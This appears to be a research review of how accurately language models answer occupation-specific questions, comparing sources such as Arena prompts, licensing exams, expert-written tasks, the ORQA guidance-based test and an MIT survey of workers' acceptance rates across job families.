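- **Generic:** How do I tell my supervisor that a job will take longer than planned?
- **Textbook:** What is lack of fusion, and what causes it?
- **From the job:** I'm MIG welding 12 mm plate vertical down with short-circuit transfer. The beads look fine, but my bend tests keep opening up along the edge of the weld. What should I change?

The last question gives a welder several clues. Short-circuit transfer puts little heat into the metal, so on thick plate it may not melt the sides of the joint. Welding downwards makes this worse, because molten metal can run ahead of the arc and shield the plate from it. A good answer would suggest welding upwards or switching to a hotter process, and warn that the written procedure for the job may not allow either change without approval.

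Welders would beat outsiders on the textbook question from memory, but the gap would probably almost close if the outsiders had ten minutes with a search engine. On the question from the job, outsiders might find a list of causes and still not know which one applied. It therefore seems best to let outsiders look things up when measuring $G(q)$. Workers can search too, so a model that only repeats the textbook adds little.

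Generic questions also make differences between occupations look smaller. If a share $g$ of a test is generic and the model does equally well on that share for every occupation, the measured difference between two occupations is only $1-g$ times the difference on the remaining questions. For example, if the model scores 20 points higher for programmers than for welders on job-specific questions and 60% of the test is generic, the test will show a difference of 8 points.

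Measuring $G(q)$ properly means paying two groups of people for every question, so it is cheaper to look at who asks it. In the chat data that Gu and colleagues analysed, legal professionals wrote 16.58% of the prompts about drafting pleadings, motions and briefs, more than four times their share of all legal prompts, but only 1.52% of those about visas and citizenship. Technology professionals wrote half of the prompts about running large-scale infrastructure, also well above their usual share. Who asks a question is only a rough guide, since people outside the legal profession still wrote about five in six of the prompts about pleadings, and asking a question is not evidence of being able to answer it.

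### Where test builders get their questions

No source does well on every count. The ratings of realism and cost below are rough judgements.

| Source | Realism | Cost | Answer key | Jobs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written questions | Low | Very low | Another model's answer, or none | Any job with a title |
| Public forums | High, though posts often omit details | Low | Replies of uneven quality | Jobs whose members discuss work online |
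| Live user prompts | High, but the asker's job is usually unknown | Low for a chatbot's operator | None, only users' votes | Mostly desk work |
| Licensing exams | Moderate, often close to a textbook | Low | Official | Licensed occupations |
| Expert-written tasks | High | High | Experts' marking criteria | Fields where the builder can recruit |
| Exams generated from O\*NET tasks | Moderate | Low | Written by the model that wrote the exam | Tasks that fit the test format |

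Krishnan and colleagues use a further source, the websites of regulators, licensing bodies and professional organisations, which they turn into questions with traceable answers.

Forums are probably the easiest place to find questions like the one about the bend tests, because welders post there when something has gone wrong. But nobody certifies the replies, and the whole thread may be in a model's training data. Official exam questions copied from websites cause similar problems. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro*, checked an earlier Korean test built from exam questions that people had uploaded to websites. They found faults such as leaked answers in 7.66% of the test questions, and 1.88% of the data overlapped with a large collection of web text.

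### Live prompts and Arena's 23 fields

LMArena, now called Arena, is a website where users compare two models' answers to their prompt and vote for the better one. Its *Arena Expert and Occupational Categories* describes how the company sorts these prompts into 23 fields. The company started from the Standard Occupational Classification and adapted it to what users ask about. It merged law with government, split Computer and Mathematical into three fields, added others such as Philosophy, Religion, and Theology, and dropped Military for lack of prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash labels each prompt by its main subject or the problem the user wants to solve, and a prompt can get several labels or none.

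About 28% of prompts fall under Software and IT Services, 25% under Writing, Literature, and Language, and 17% under Life, Physical, and Social Science. Two more fields (entertainment, sports and media; business, management and finance) are each about as large as the science field. These five shares add up to more than 100% because a prompt can fall under more than one field. The other 18 fields, including production, construction and farming, are smaller. LMArena created leaderboards for only eight fields: the five largest plus mathematics, law and government, and medicine.

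On 22 November 2026, Software and IT Services still accounted for 3,086,586 of the 9,241,799 votes on Arena's full text leaderboard, about a third (Arena, 2026). To find good all-round models, LMArena recalculated its ratings with equal weight for each of the eight largest fields. It left out the smaller fields because they would have made the results too noisy, so the occupations with the fewest prompts had no influence on which model counted as the best generalist.

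The labels describe what a prompt is about, not who wrote it. LMArena also uses a language model to mark prompts that seem to come from an expert, about 5.5% of the total. An Arena help page describes these as "created by expert contributors", but the model is given only the text, which can't confirm anyone's job. The marked prompts vary. One concerns a rail accident in which a track team reported "Clear on Main", meaning it was still on the main line. That comes close to a practitioner-specific question, although the user explains the phrase. Another asks for an explanation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a textbook question. A third is a long pitch for a video game in which a monster abducts a pizza delivery man.

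Like the win rates in *OccuQuest*, Arena's ratings are relative to other models, so they can't show which occupations a model serves worst. Gemini 4 Carbon led both leaderboards in November 2026, with 1,549 points for software and 1,527 overall, but the higher software score doesn't mean that its answers about software were better than its other answers.

### Licensing exams

An official body publishes the answers to licensing exams and sets the pass mark, so researchers don't have to write their own answer key. They have used professional exams for years. *Professional Certification Benchmark Dataset* (2023) collected 1,149 certifications, and OpenAI's models of the time passed roughly 39% of them.

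In *JMed48k*, Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 12,484 questions from recent exams for all 11 of Japan's national healthcare licences. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of the models. Neither is among the leading models of late 2026.

| Licence | GPT-5, text only | GPT-5, with images | Grok 4.20, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 97.9 | 92.3 | 90.1 |
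| Clinical laboratory technologist | 97.6 | 81.9 | 85.5 |
| Radiological technologist | 96.7 | 68.4 | 80.1 |
| Nurse | 96.2 | 78.4 | 90.4 |
| Physical therapist | 96.2 | 78.1 | 85.6 |
| Pharmacist | 96.1 | 90.0 | 83.8 |
| Occupational therapist | 96.0 | 59.4 | 85.6 |
| Public health nurse | 93.3 | 94.4 | 82.4 |
| Orthoptist (eye movement specialist) | 93.2 | 79.3 | 67.6 |
| Dentist | 92.9 | 69.3 | 77.0 |
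| Midwife | 90.4 | 75.6 | 78.3 |

On text-only questions, the gap between the best- and worst-scoring licences was 22.8 points for Grok 4.20 but only 7.5 for GPT-5. GPT-5's gap must be smaller partly because scores near 100 leave little room for one. Its gap was much wider on questions with images, where it scored 92.3% for physicians and 59.4% for occupational therapists.

Even this may not be bias, because many of the physicians' image questions were evidently answerable from the text. When Xun and colleagues asked the same questions without the images, the commercial models' accuracy fell by 5.7 points on the physician exam and by 39.8 on the public health nurse exam. A high score on the physicians' image questions is therefore weaker evidence that a model can read scans than it seems. The results for public health nurses are also weak evidence, since all of the reported percentages fit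 a set of just 36 image questions.

Exams for other professions show larger differences. Hong and colleagues gave models the most recent exams for 14 Korean licences and applied the official pass rules, which usually require at least 40% in every subject and 60% on average. The best models of mid-2025 passed most of the medical exams but almost none of the legal ones. The pass rules also changed how the models ranked. OpenAI's o1 had slightly higher accuracy than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (78.1% against 77.7%) but passed 10 exams to Claude's 12, because a candidate with a good average can still fail because of one weak subject.

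The models also did notably better on law questions translated from an existing English test than on Korean ones. So a result for "lawyers" may apply to only one country's law.

Technical and vocational exams extend the method beyond the classic professions. Hong and colleagues also tested models on 100 Korean technical qualifications, and leading models scored below 80% in mining, architecture and safety management. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) reports a baseline score of 51.94% for an open model on the US exam for reactor operators. The paper attributes this partly to the shortage of public text about running reactors, but the model was also much smaller than those that passed medical and bar exams.

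*LLMzSzŁ* (2025) includes Polish vocational exams in mechanical, mining and farming trades. In agriculture and forestry, models answered 48 to 55% of questions correctly, while the pass rate for students has exceeded 90% since 2017. The two figures measure different things and the models are now old, but few other benchmarks include results from people entering a trade.

Exams are still a limited source of questions. Candidates take them before they start the job, so the questions tend to resemble textbook problems more than the ones that come up at work. Many occupations have no licence. Welders usually qualify by making a test weld for an inspector to examine, which a chatbot can't do.

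### Tasks written by experts

The most direct way to get realistic questions is to pay people who do the work to write them. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, for *Xpertbench*, a set of 1,346 tasks in more than 80 categories. They recruited over 1,000 experts with at least three years' practical experience and let each submit at most three tasks. They trained the experts on how a professional task differs from an exam question. In one finance task, the model acts as a credit analyst, compares two American defence companies over 2022 and 2023, and works out from their annual reports how quickly each was replacing the orders it had filled.

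Each task comes with a marking scheme, usually of 15 to 40 statements that are either true or false of an answer. A language model drafted the scheme, an expert rewrote it and gave each statement a weight $w_i$ from 1 to 10, and a second expert reviewed it. With $x_i = 1$ for a statement that holds and 0 for one that doesn't, the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

An answer can therefore earn partial credit, which suits long pieces of work better than a single right answer would.

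On a subset of 245 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score, at 66.2%. The differences between fields were larger than those between the best models. GPT-5.4, for example, scored 84.7% in finance and 42.8% in engineering and applied sciences. All 14 models scored lowest in engineering. They may be worse at engineering, or the engineers may have written harder tasks or stricter marking schemes. Scores from other engineers would help distinguish these explanations, but the results include none.

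Liu and colleagues' choice of tasks makes comparisons between fields even harder. They told experts to write tasks that leading models would probably fail, then kept those on which models did poorly. Hong and colleagues similarly removed from their technical exams any question that at least four of seven small models had answered correctly. This filtering keeps a test useful as models improve. But if models are better at accounting than at mining, it removes more accounting questions, and the remaining questions understate the difference.

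XpertBench, too, covers only professional and academic work. Its tasks span seven fields: finance, law, education (329 tasks), engineering, humanities and social sciences, computer science, and healthcare (75 tasks). A benchmark developer using the same method could also recruit welders, but XpertBench's recruits came largely from elite universities and licensed professions.

### Exams generated from O\*NET tasks

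del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-building benchmarks*, a working paper from the Brookings Institution, tried to avoid the cost of experts by having language models write the exams. They started with 2,058 core O\*NET tasks from 123 occupations in business and finance, computing and mathematics, and management. Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed the materials and tools that an exam on each task would need. The researchers kept tasks that someone could do remotely, with only text and data and no tools such as a spreadsheet or web browser. This left 149 tasks, or 7%. The share was lowest in computing and mathematics, at 3.9%, because so much of that work involves running code.

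For each remaining task, a model wrote an overview, instructions for the candidate, made-up materials such as a set of accounts, a required answer format, an answer key and a program to mark submissions. Automatic checks rejected an exam if, for example, its answer key didn't get full marks. Claude's exams passed these checks 83% of the time, while OpenAI's o3's passed only 16% of the time. One rejected exam was meant to test whether a programmer could fix errors, but candidates only had to report whether their own program passed.

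The leading models had median scores of 65 to 79%. The average rose from 40.5% for models released in 2024 to 66.5% for those released in 2025, partly because the newer models followed instructions better. GPT-4o failed to submit a valid answer almost half the time, often because it explained how to do the exam instead of doing it.

Scores on single tasks ranged from 6.7% (analysing records of births, deaths and disease) to 100% (scheduling classes). Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler suggest that models are better at discussing work than at doing calculations. They contrast helping to develop a budget (98.1%) with calculating an online merchant's revenue and expenses (12.9%). However, models scored 81% on another calculation for the same occupation, working out subtotals, taxes and shipping costs. An unusually hard or faulty exam could explain the 12.9% score just as well.

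There is good reason to doubt the exams, because a model's score can depend heavily on which model wrote them. For 13 tasks, three models each wrote a valid exam. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 72.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro's exams and 26.2% on o3's. An O\*NET task description evidently leaves so much open that the choice of exam writer can affect the score more than the occupation does. Practitioners could say which version was closer to their work, but the automatic checks don't involve practitioners.

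### Which jobs the tests miss

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 agent benchmarks with 72,342 tasks in total. GPT-5 matched a large sample of the tasks to O\*NET job families, and human reviewers agreed with about nine in ten of its choices. Most of the benchmarking effort went into Computer and Mathematical work, which accounts for 7.6% of US employment.

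Some of the neglected fields are not manual. Wang and colleagues used another model to estimate how much of each field's work is digital, then compared that estimate with the field's share of benchmark examples.

| Job family | Digital share of work | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and Engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that benchmark builders favour fields where tasks are easy to write down and results are easy to check. Their figures cover only agent benchmarks, which require a model to act over several steps. Law has plenty of ordinary question-and-answer tests, and Wang and colleagues accept that many fields that look neglected are well covered by such tests.

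Wang and colleagues added two benchmarks to represent physical work, but found that instructions in such tests are often as simple as "pick up trash". A task can also match an occupation without being specific to it. More than three quarters of the examples matched several job families. Building a music recommendation system, for instance, could count as either media or computing.

A broader count shows a similar gap. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigns 452 public benchmarks of all kinds to O\*NET's 41 general work activities. Seventeen activities, all physical or managerial, have no benchmark. The matching is generous, since a French version of the general-knowledge test MMLU counts towards "Assisting and Caring for Others". Even so, "Controlling Machines and Processes" has only one benchmark, a test of spatial reasoning for robots.

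## How accurately do models answer questions drawn from occupational rules and guidance?

Regulators and professional bodies publish rules and guidance online for many trades that test builders have neglected, such as sheet metal work, butchery and pest control. In September 2026 Krishnan and colleagues used such guidance to build ORQA, a test of 480 multiple-choice questions drawn from 187 websites and covering 116 occupations. The best of the 15 models they tested answered 62.4% correctly from memory. Scores differed greatly between occupations, but the differences did not follow the divide between office and manual work. The score for a single occupation is often based on three or four questions.

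### How a safety guideline becomes a test question

For each O\*NET occupation, Krishnan and colleagues kept a list of approved websites. GPT-4o mini searched for documents, and a program rejected any from sites not on the list. The lists contain no research publishers, so ORQA tests knowledge of what official bodies tell workers to do rather than of research findings.

One question for veterinarians comes from *Anesthetic Gases* (1999), guidelines from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). During an operation, staff can breathe in anaesthetic gas that leaks from masks, tubes and valves. The guidelines include a recommended ceiling of 2 parts per million (ppm) for any halogenated anaesthetic, such as halothane or isoflurane, sampled over no more than an hour.

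Turning such a passage into a test question took five steps:

1. GPT-4o copied an excerpt of one to three consecutive sentences, in this case the limit, and noted which task and occupation it concerned.
2. GPT-4o wrote a question with six options. The correct option had to follow from the excerpt. The wrong ones had to come from the same document, which gives several other limits, such as 25 ppm for nitrous oxide. Every question also includes "All of the above" and "None of the above".
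3. Claude Haiku 4.5, a model from a different company, checked the question. The excerpt had to support the answer, for example, and general knowledge alone could not be enough to rule out a wrong option.
4. GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried the question without the document. If all three got it right, it counted as too easy.
5. A final filter, which the team had tuned to human reviewers' judgements, decided whether the question was good enough to keep.

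A question that failed a check was rewritten and then resumed the process at that check. The team also capped each website's share of an occupation's questions, usually at 30%, and searched for more material on occupations with few questions.

This method lets anyone trace an answer to a published sentence, but that sentence may not settle the question, as the veterinary example shows. OSHA's guidelines are advisory, and the agency has no enforceable limit for these gases. The 2 ppm figure is a 1977 recommendation from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency. According to a more recent NIOSH report, no recommended limit exists for isoflurane, desflurane or sevoflurane, the three most commonly used anaesthetics. *Waste Anesthetic Gases as a Veterinary Workplace Hazard*, a reference page by Dorman revised in June 2026, gives 2 ppm for halogenated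 gases used alone but 0.5 ppm for those used with nitrous oxide. The ORQA question leaves out this condition. A vet who knew all this would probably still pick 2 ppm, but one who works only with isoflurane could argue for "None of the above".

In practice, a vet might be more likely to ask whether a smell of gas in the operating room matters than to ask for the recommended exposure limit. The smell matters because, in a study cited by OSHA, fewer than half of people could smell halothane until it reached 125 times that limit. A model could know the limit and still miss this. Krishnan and colleagues accept that a correct answer on ORQA shows agreement with a particular source, not that the model would make the right decision at work.

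### Scores from memory and with web search

Each model answered every question three times, seeing only the question and the six options. Random guessing would score 16.7%. The table gives the results for the three best models, in percent.

| Model | Multiple choice | Written answers | Multiple choice, weighted by wage bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.4 | 53.1 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.3 | 54.2 | 64.2 |
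| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.7 | 50.6 | 63.4 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro came fourth on multiple choice, with 56.2%. The open models scored between 33.9% and 40.8%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model in the test, scored 33.3%.

For the written answers, models saw no options and could write up to five lines. Three LLM judges from different companies voted on whether each answer was right. Scores fell by 6 to 9 points, presumably because recognising a figure is easier than recalling it. The last column weights each occupation by the total wages that US employers pay for it. This weighting raised scores by about 4 points, so the models did somewhat better on the occupations that account for most pay.

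Web search made a larger difference, raising the leading models' scores by nearly 20 points, to about 78 to 80% on multiple choice and 71 to 73% on written answers. By comparison, scores without search rose 27 points from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4. Krishnan and colleagues describe many of the failures without search as "retrieval-shaped", meaning that the model lacked a fact that a search could find. A worker whose chatbot has search switched on can therefore expect better answers to such questions than the scores without search suggest.

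ORQA is a favourable test for search, though, because each question came from a document that an automated search had found, so the answer is always somewhere online. A welder whose bend tests keep failing may find no page that answers the question. Krishnan and colleagues also report the gain only for the whole test, not for each occupation, so it is unclear whether search narrows the gap between occupations or raises all the scores together.

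A test of a single profession supports their diagnosis. For *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026) wrote 142 questions about rules that Australian clinicians have to follow, such as which medicines the government subsidises and which services a doctor may bill for. Each of 28 models answered the questions twice, once from memory and once with the text of the relevant rule. The models scored between 51.5% and 92.7% from memory. In 791 cases, a model got at least one of the two versions wrong, and in 684 of these (86%) it was wrong from memory but right with the rule. The models gave wrong answers with the rule in only 107 of more than 3,000 cases.

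Models with web search still missed about a fifth of ORQA's questions, perhaps partly because finding the right rule is harder than being given it. Epstein, a general practitioner, wrote all the answer keys, and nobody has yet reviewed them independently. But a few wrong keys would hardly change the broad result, because the same keys applied whether or not the model was given the rule.

Epstein also found a fault that ORQA can't detect. On five immunisation questions, the official guideline deliberately gives no instruction, and the correct response was to point this out, but the models gave an instruction in 82% of their answers. Most models also rarely declined to answer when they couldn't give the correct rule, and the share of confident wrong answers ranged from 6.6% to 47.8%. A clinician wouldn't easily be able to tell that these answers were wrong.

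### Newer models

None of the 15 models in ORQA is among the leading models of December 2026. Epstein's test includes two of those 15, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 77.9% and 63.2% from memory. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored 92.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 86.1%. Epstein ran Claude through a different service with slightly different instructions, however.

Results from a broader recall test also suggest that ORQA's scores understate what current models know. *AA-Omniscience*, run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, consists of closed-book questions about business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 46% on it and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55%. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, even though the firm had removed questions that had become too easy.

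These results may still be a fair guide to which occupations models serve worst, but only if models' knowledge has grown at a similar rate across occupations, and there is some reason to doubt that. When the firm introduced the test, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that models from three different companies led in its six fields, so a new model could improve a lot in law and little in health. The choice of questions also matters, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on this test but lower on ORQA.

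### Which occupations had the lowest scores?

Answering from memory, leading models scored 78 to 80% on the 52 questions for healthcare practitioners, 44 to 46% on the 13 for installation, maintenance and repair, and 36 to 43% on the 23 for office and administrative support. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between healthcare and office support, because the models would have had to miss about 20 more healthcare questions to score as low as they did on office support. The gap between repair and office support amounts to about one of the 13 repair questions and may be due to chance.

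The group names can also suggest broader coverage than the questions provide. Nine of the 23 office questions concern freight forwarders, whose work involves shipping rules that receptionists don't need. All nine questions for building and grounds cleaning and maintenance concern pest control workers, and food preparation and serving has only one question. ORQA samples 21 of the 23 major groups in the *Standard Occupational Classification*, leaving out the military and healthcare support. Healthcare support includes nursing assistants and home health aides, so the high healthcare score applies only to doctors, nurses and other practitioners.

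Scores for single occupations are more extreme, as this selection shows. The figures are percentages of correct answers from memory.

| Occupation | Questions | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental economists | 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Butchers and meat cutters | 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Financial managers | 3 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Healthcare social workers | 4 | 75 | 83 | 8 |
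| Physicists | 4 | 8 | 17 | 0 |
| Fish and game wardens | 3 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Sheet metal workers | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Actuaries | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Desk jobs and manual jobs both appear among the occupations with the highest and lowest accuracy. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, answered every question for butchers correctly, and many models scored above 90% for electricians. The best models in the test answered none of the questions for actuaries correctly.

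Krishnan and colleagues sorted the occupations by hand into digital jobs, meaning office work with information, and non-digital jobs, which they define as hands-on, in-person, clinical or field work. Averaged over all 15 models, accuracy was 48.1% for digital jobs and 47.6% for non-digital jobs. However, the non-digital group includes both surgeons and sheet metal workers, so high scores for clinical jobs may have raised its average and hidden weaker results for the trades.

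Pay was a poor guide to accuracy as well. Across occupations, the correlation between average wage and accuracy was 0.22, so wages account for about 5% of the variation. Weighting occupations by the number of people in them reduced the correlation to −0.02. These results count against the idea that models answer well for well-paid desk workers and poorly for everyone else. They don't rule out a moderate link between pay and accuracy, because each occupation's score comes from only three or four questions, and scores that imprecise would make even a real link look weak.

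The hardest questions have more in common with each other than the hardest occupations do. Many require an exact number or code, such as the limit on exposure to sudden loud noise for slaughterers and meat packers. Another hard question, for tool and die makers, is about what a worker must check before moving the ram of a punch press forward in small steps. The correct answer is one specific action, so general advice to follow safety procedures gets no credit.

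This may help explain why healthcare did so well. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that models scored highly for nurse practitioners because the questions came from state licensing boards and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Presumably, far more websites repeat that agency's advice than repeat a rule about punch presses. Models' medical knowledge is uneven too. In Epstein's results, accuracy across all models was lowest on the rules for prescribing subsidised medicines, at 56.0%. A doctor could therefore get good answers about treatment but poor ones about the subsidy rules.

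### How reliable are the scores for single occupations?

ORQA has just over four questions per occupation on average, and ten of the 116 occupations have only one or two. Asking each question three times shows how consistent a model is but adds little information about the occupation. Average accuracy across the models was 20% or lower on 40% of the questions and 80% or higher on 38%. An occupation with three questions can therefore easily score 0 or 100, and chance alone would produce some of the zeros.

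The leading models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, with a correlation of 0.94 between GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. So if both score zero for actuaries, the second score adds little evidence beyond the first.

A score of zero can also indicate a faulty question. Random guessing would get about one answer in six right, so a model that is wrong every time may be repeatedly choosing the same tempting option. That option might be a common misconception, or it might be correct and the answer key wrong. Human reviewers and the automated system agreed only 67% of the time when they labelled the quality of questions. If one of an occupation's three questions is faulty, a third of its score is invalid.

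Removing the questions that all three small models answered correctly can make differences between occupations look smaller, as with the other tests that filter out easy questions. It also distorts the results of those three models, because each remaining question is one that at least one of them got wrong. The correlation between GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 0.07, so comparisons that involve these models are unreliable.

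Some questions test knowledge of one document that most people in the occupation never use. One question for flight attendants is about boarding pay under the labour agreement at a single airline, GoJet, when passengers on a delayed flight have to get off and board again. GoJet's attendants might well ask this, but attendants at other airlines would have no reason to know the answer. GPT-5.4 scored 11% on the flight attendant questions, but a low score on questions like this is weak evidence that a model serves the occupation badly.

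Krishnan and colleagues report no scores from practitioners, so it is impossible to calculate how far a model falls short of a competent worker. Sheet metal workers might not remember these rules either, and might look them up instead. If so, a score of zero may reflect the questions more than how well models serve the trade.

Models might also have seen the source documents in training. To check, Krishnan and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on documents from before and after its training data ended. Fourteen of the 15 models did at least as well on the later documents, whereas they should have done worse if they had only memorised documents. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored 59.6% on the earlier documents and 76.5% on the later ones.

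The check is weak, however. The team could date only 219 of the 480 questions, and for 133 of those it had to assume a date for the whole website. Only three questions came from after GPT-5.4's cutoff. The later questions may also have been easier. In addition, a new document can repeat an old rule. Dorman's page, for example, was revised in 2026 but gives a limit that NIOSH has recommended since 1977, so a model could have learned it from many older pages.

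### Do other questions produce the same ranking?

Krishnan and colleagues also built a version of the test from online forums. GPT-4o turned discussions into six-option questions, and the answer with the most votes counted as correct. This version has 1,444 questions on 758 occupations, or about two per occupation.

The ranking of occupations changed. Healthcare practitioners lost their large lead and ranked next to office and administrative support, near the middle of the groups. Scores for sheet metal workers, which had been zero with the best models, were now between 11% and 67% depending on the model. Scores for electricians fell from above 90% with many models to between 7% and 73%. These two occupations have only three and five forum questions, so their scores are no more precise than before. The change for healthcare is stronger evidence because that group is much larger. It suggests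 that the high healthcare score depends at least partly on the use of official guidance.

Comparing ORQA with GDPval, in which experts judge a model's work against a professional's, gives a similar result. The two tests rank the five models they share in much the same order (rank correlation 0.90), but they rank occupations differently. The table shows the nine occupations that appear in both, with ORQA accuracy averaged over all 15 models. The GDPval win rate is high if models won at least 50% of comparisons, middling if they won 25 to 49%, and low if they won less than 25%.

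| Occupation | GDPval win rate | ORQA accuracy | ORQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal financial advisors | High | 64.2% | 8 |
| Lawyers | High | 42.2% | 6 |
| Real estate sales agents | High | 32.6% | 3 |
| Industrial engineers | Middling | 94.1% | 3 |
| Mechanical engineers | Middling | 67.5% | 8 |
| Software developers | Middling | 65.9% | 3 |
| Financial managers | Middling | 57.0% | 3 |
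| Real estate brokers | Middling | 28.4% | 9 |
| Nurse practitioners | Low | 82.8% | 4 |

ORQA accuracy averages 46% for the three occupations with high GDPval win rates and 63% for the five with middling ones, and it is 83% for nurse practitioners, the only occupation with a low win rate. Average accuracy is therefore lower where win rates are higher, although Krishnan and colleagues describe the two tests as agreeing in direction. Nine occupations are too few to establish that the tests conflict, and the tests measure different skills. For lawyers, GDPval tasks involve writing long documents, while ORQA questions involve identifying the exact provision in a source. A model can be good at drafting and bad at recalling provisions, so neither score alone shows how well it serves lawyers. Experienced workers' ratings of models' work also conflict with ORQA's ranking.

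## How often do experienced workers accept the models' work, occupation by occupation?

In ORQA, leading models correctly answered fewer than half of the questions for installation, maintenance and repair workers. But when people with experience of these jobs rated models' written work, they accepted 69% of it, the highest share for any job family. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) reports these ratings from a survey by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They collected 60,845 ratings of answers that 41 models gave to 12,078 examples of work tasks, released their first results in April 2026 and revised them in July.

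### How the survey worked

GPT-4 first filtered 18,786 O\*NET tasks, keeping the 11,768 on which it estimated that a text-only language model would cut a worker's time by at least 10%. This removed purely physical work. GPT-5 then wrote six short examples of nearly every remaining task. Each example had to contain all the necessary information and require only a written answer. Five of the 41 models answered each example, in no more than 700 words. The results so far cover 6,648 tasks.

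In one example, a restaurant's till has failed and a waiter must write three bills by hand, with a happy-hour discount, a gift card and separate taxes on food and alcohol. Two of the bills share a $12 plate of calamari at half price, so each should include $3. One model put $6 on each, charging the guests twice what they owed for the dish.

Other examples ask for writing about a task instead of the task itself. O\*NET lists helping students outside class as part of some teachers' work, but the example for it asks for an outline of a 30-minute video call with a student whose essay needs revision. An answer can get the top rating even if no student has learned anything. The results therefore describe the part of a job that someone can put in writing, which may be most of a lawyer's work but little of a roofer's.

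Mertens and colleagues recruited the raters through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Raters needed at least six months' experience in the occupation. They confirmed that an example was realistic and then rated the five answers, without knowing that AI had written them. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, for reasons such as failed attention checks and repetitive ratings. They could verify work experience directly for only some raters, but those raters' scores did not differ meaningfully from the others'.

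The ratings run from 1 to 9 and describe how a manager would view the answer.

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Not useful; someone has to redo most or all of it |
| 4–6 | Useful, but needs edits |
| 7 | Usable without edits, and just good enough |
| 8 | Usable without edits, and as good as an average worker's |
| 9 | Usable without edits, and better than an average worker's |

A rating of 7 counts as acceptable because it is the lowest rating that means the work needs no changes. Mertens and colleagues chose this threshold because they were studying automation. It is strict for judging how well a chatbot serves a worker, since a welder might still find an answer useful if it needs a small correction.

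Across all models and tasks, workers gave 60.0% of answers at least a 7, 49.7% at least an 8 and 27.0% a 9. These averages include small and old models. For the best models of each period, acceptance of their work on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The newest model in the survey dates from August 2025, so current models would probably do better.

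### Acceptance rates by job family

The table lists all 22 job families in the survey. The last column shows how acceptance changes with task length, using a measure explained below.

| Job family | Accepted (%) | Ratings | Average task length (hours) | Effect of length (β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0 | 920 | 5.1 | None detected |
| Construction and extraction | 68.4 | 665 | 12.1 | None detected |
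| Healthcare support | 68.0 | 1,060 | 1.3 | None detected |
| Farming, fishing and forestry | 68.0 | 175 | 4.5 | None detected |
| Production | 67.9 | 1,425 | 3.3 | None detected |
| Building and grounds cleaning and maintenance | 66.8 | 355 | 6.6 | None detected |
| Transportation and material moving | 66.0 | 1,110 | 1.4 | None detected |
| Personal care and service | 65.5 | 1,770 | 2.9 | −0.39 |
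| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9 | 5,235 | 3.8 | None detected |
| Protective service | 64.9 | 925 | 5.8 | None detected |
| Food preparation and serving | 64.8 | 1,275 | 2.4 | None detected |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9 | 5,680 | 3.2 | −0.14 |
| Sales | 62.6 | 2,965 | 4.8 | −0.18 |
| Community and social service | 61.5 | 2,015 | 11.2 | −0.24 |
| Education and library | 61.0 | 6,050 | 7.5 | −0.15 |
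| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 57.4 | 3,955 | 14.1 | −0.18 |
| Management | 56.0 | 6,510 | 16.8 | −0.28 |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6 | 5,925 | 13.7 | −0.18 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6 | 5,755 | 20.2 | −0.29 |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1 | 2,725 | 21.3 | −0.34 |
| Life, physical and social science | 54.8 | 3,750 | 16.3 | −0.24 |
| Legal | 49.8 | 600 | 10.1 | None detected |

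Xue and colleagues expected nearly the reverse when they contrasted chatbot builders with welders. The acceptance rate for Production, the job family that includes welders, is 12 points higher than for Computer and Mathematical. Most of the families with the highest acceptance rates consist of largely manual occupations, while those with the lowest consist of desk professions.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 19-point gap between repair and law. Each worker usually rated all five answers to an example, so the 600 legal ratings come from only about 120 examples. Even if each set of five ratings counted as one, the gap would be more than three times its standard error. But the top five families are within about a point of each other, so their order means little.

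Mertens and colleagues also asked how long each task would take a person. They modelled the probability that a worker accepts an answer as

$$\Pr(\text{accepted}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta \log_{10} T)}}$$

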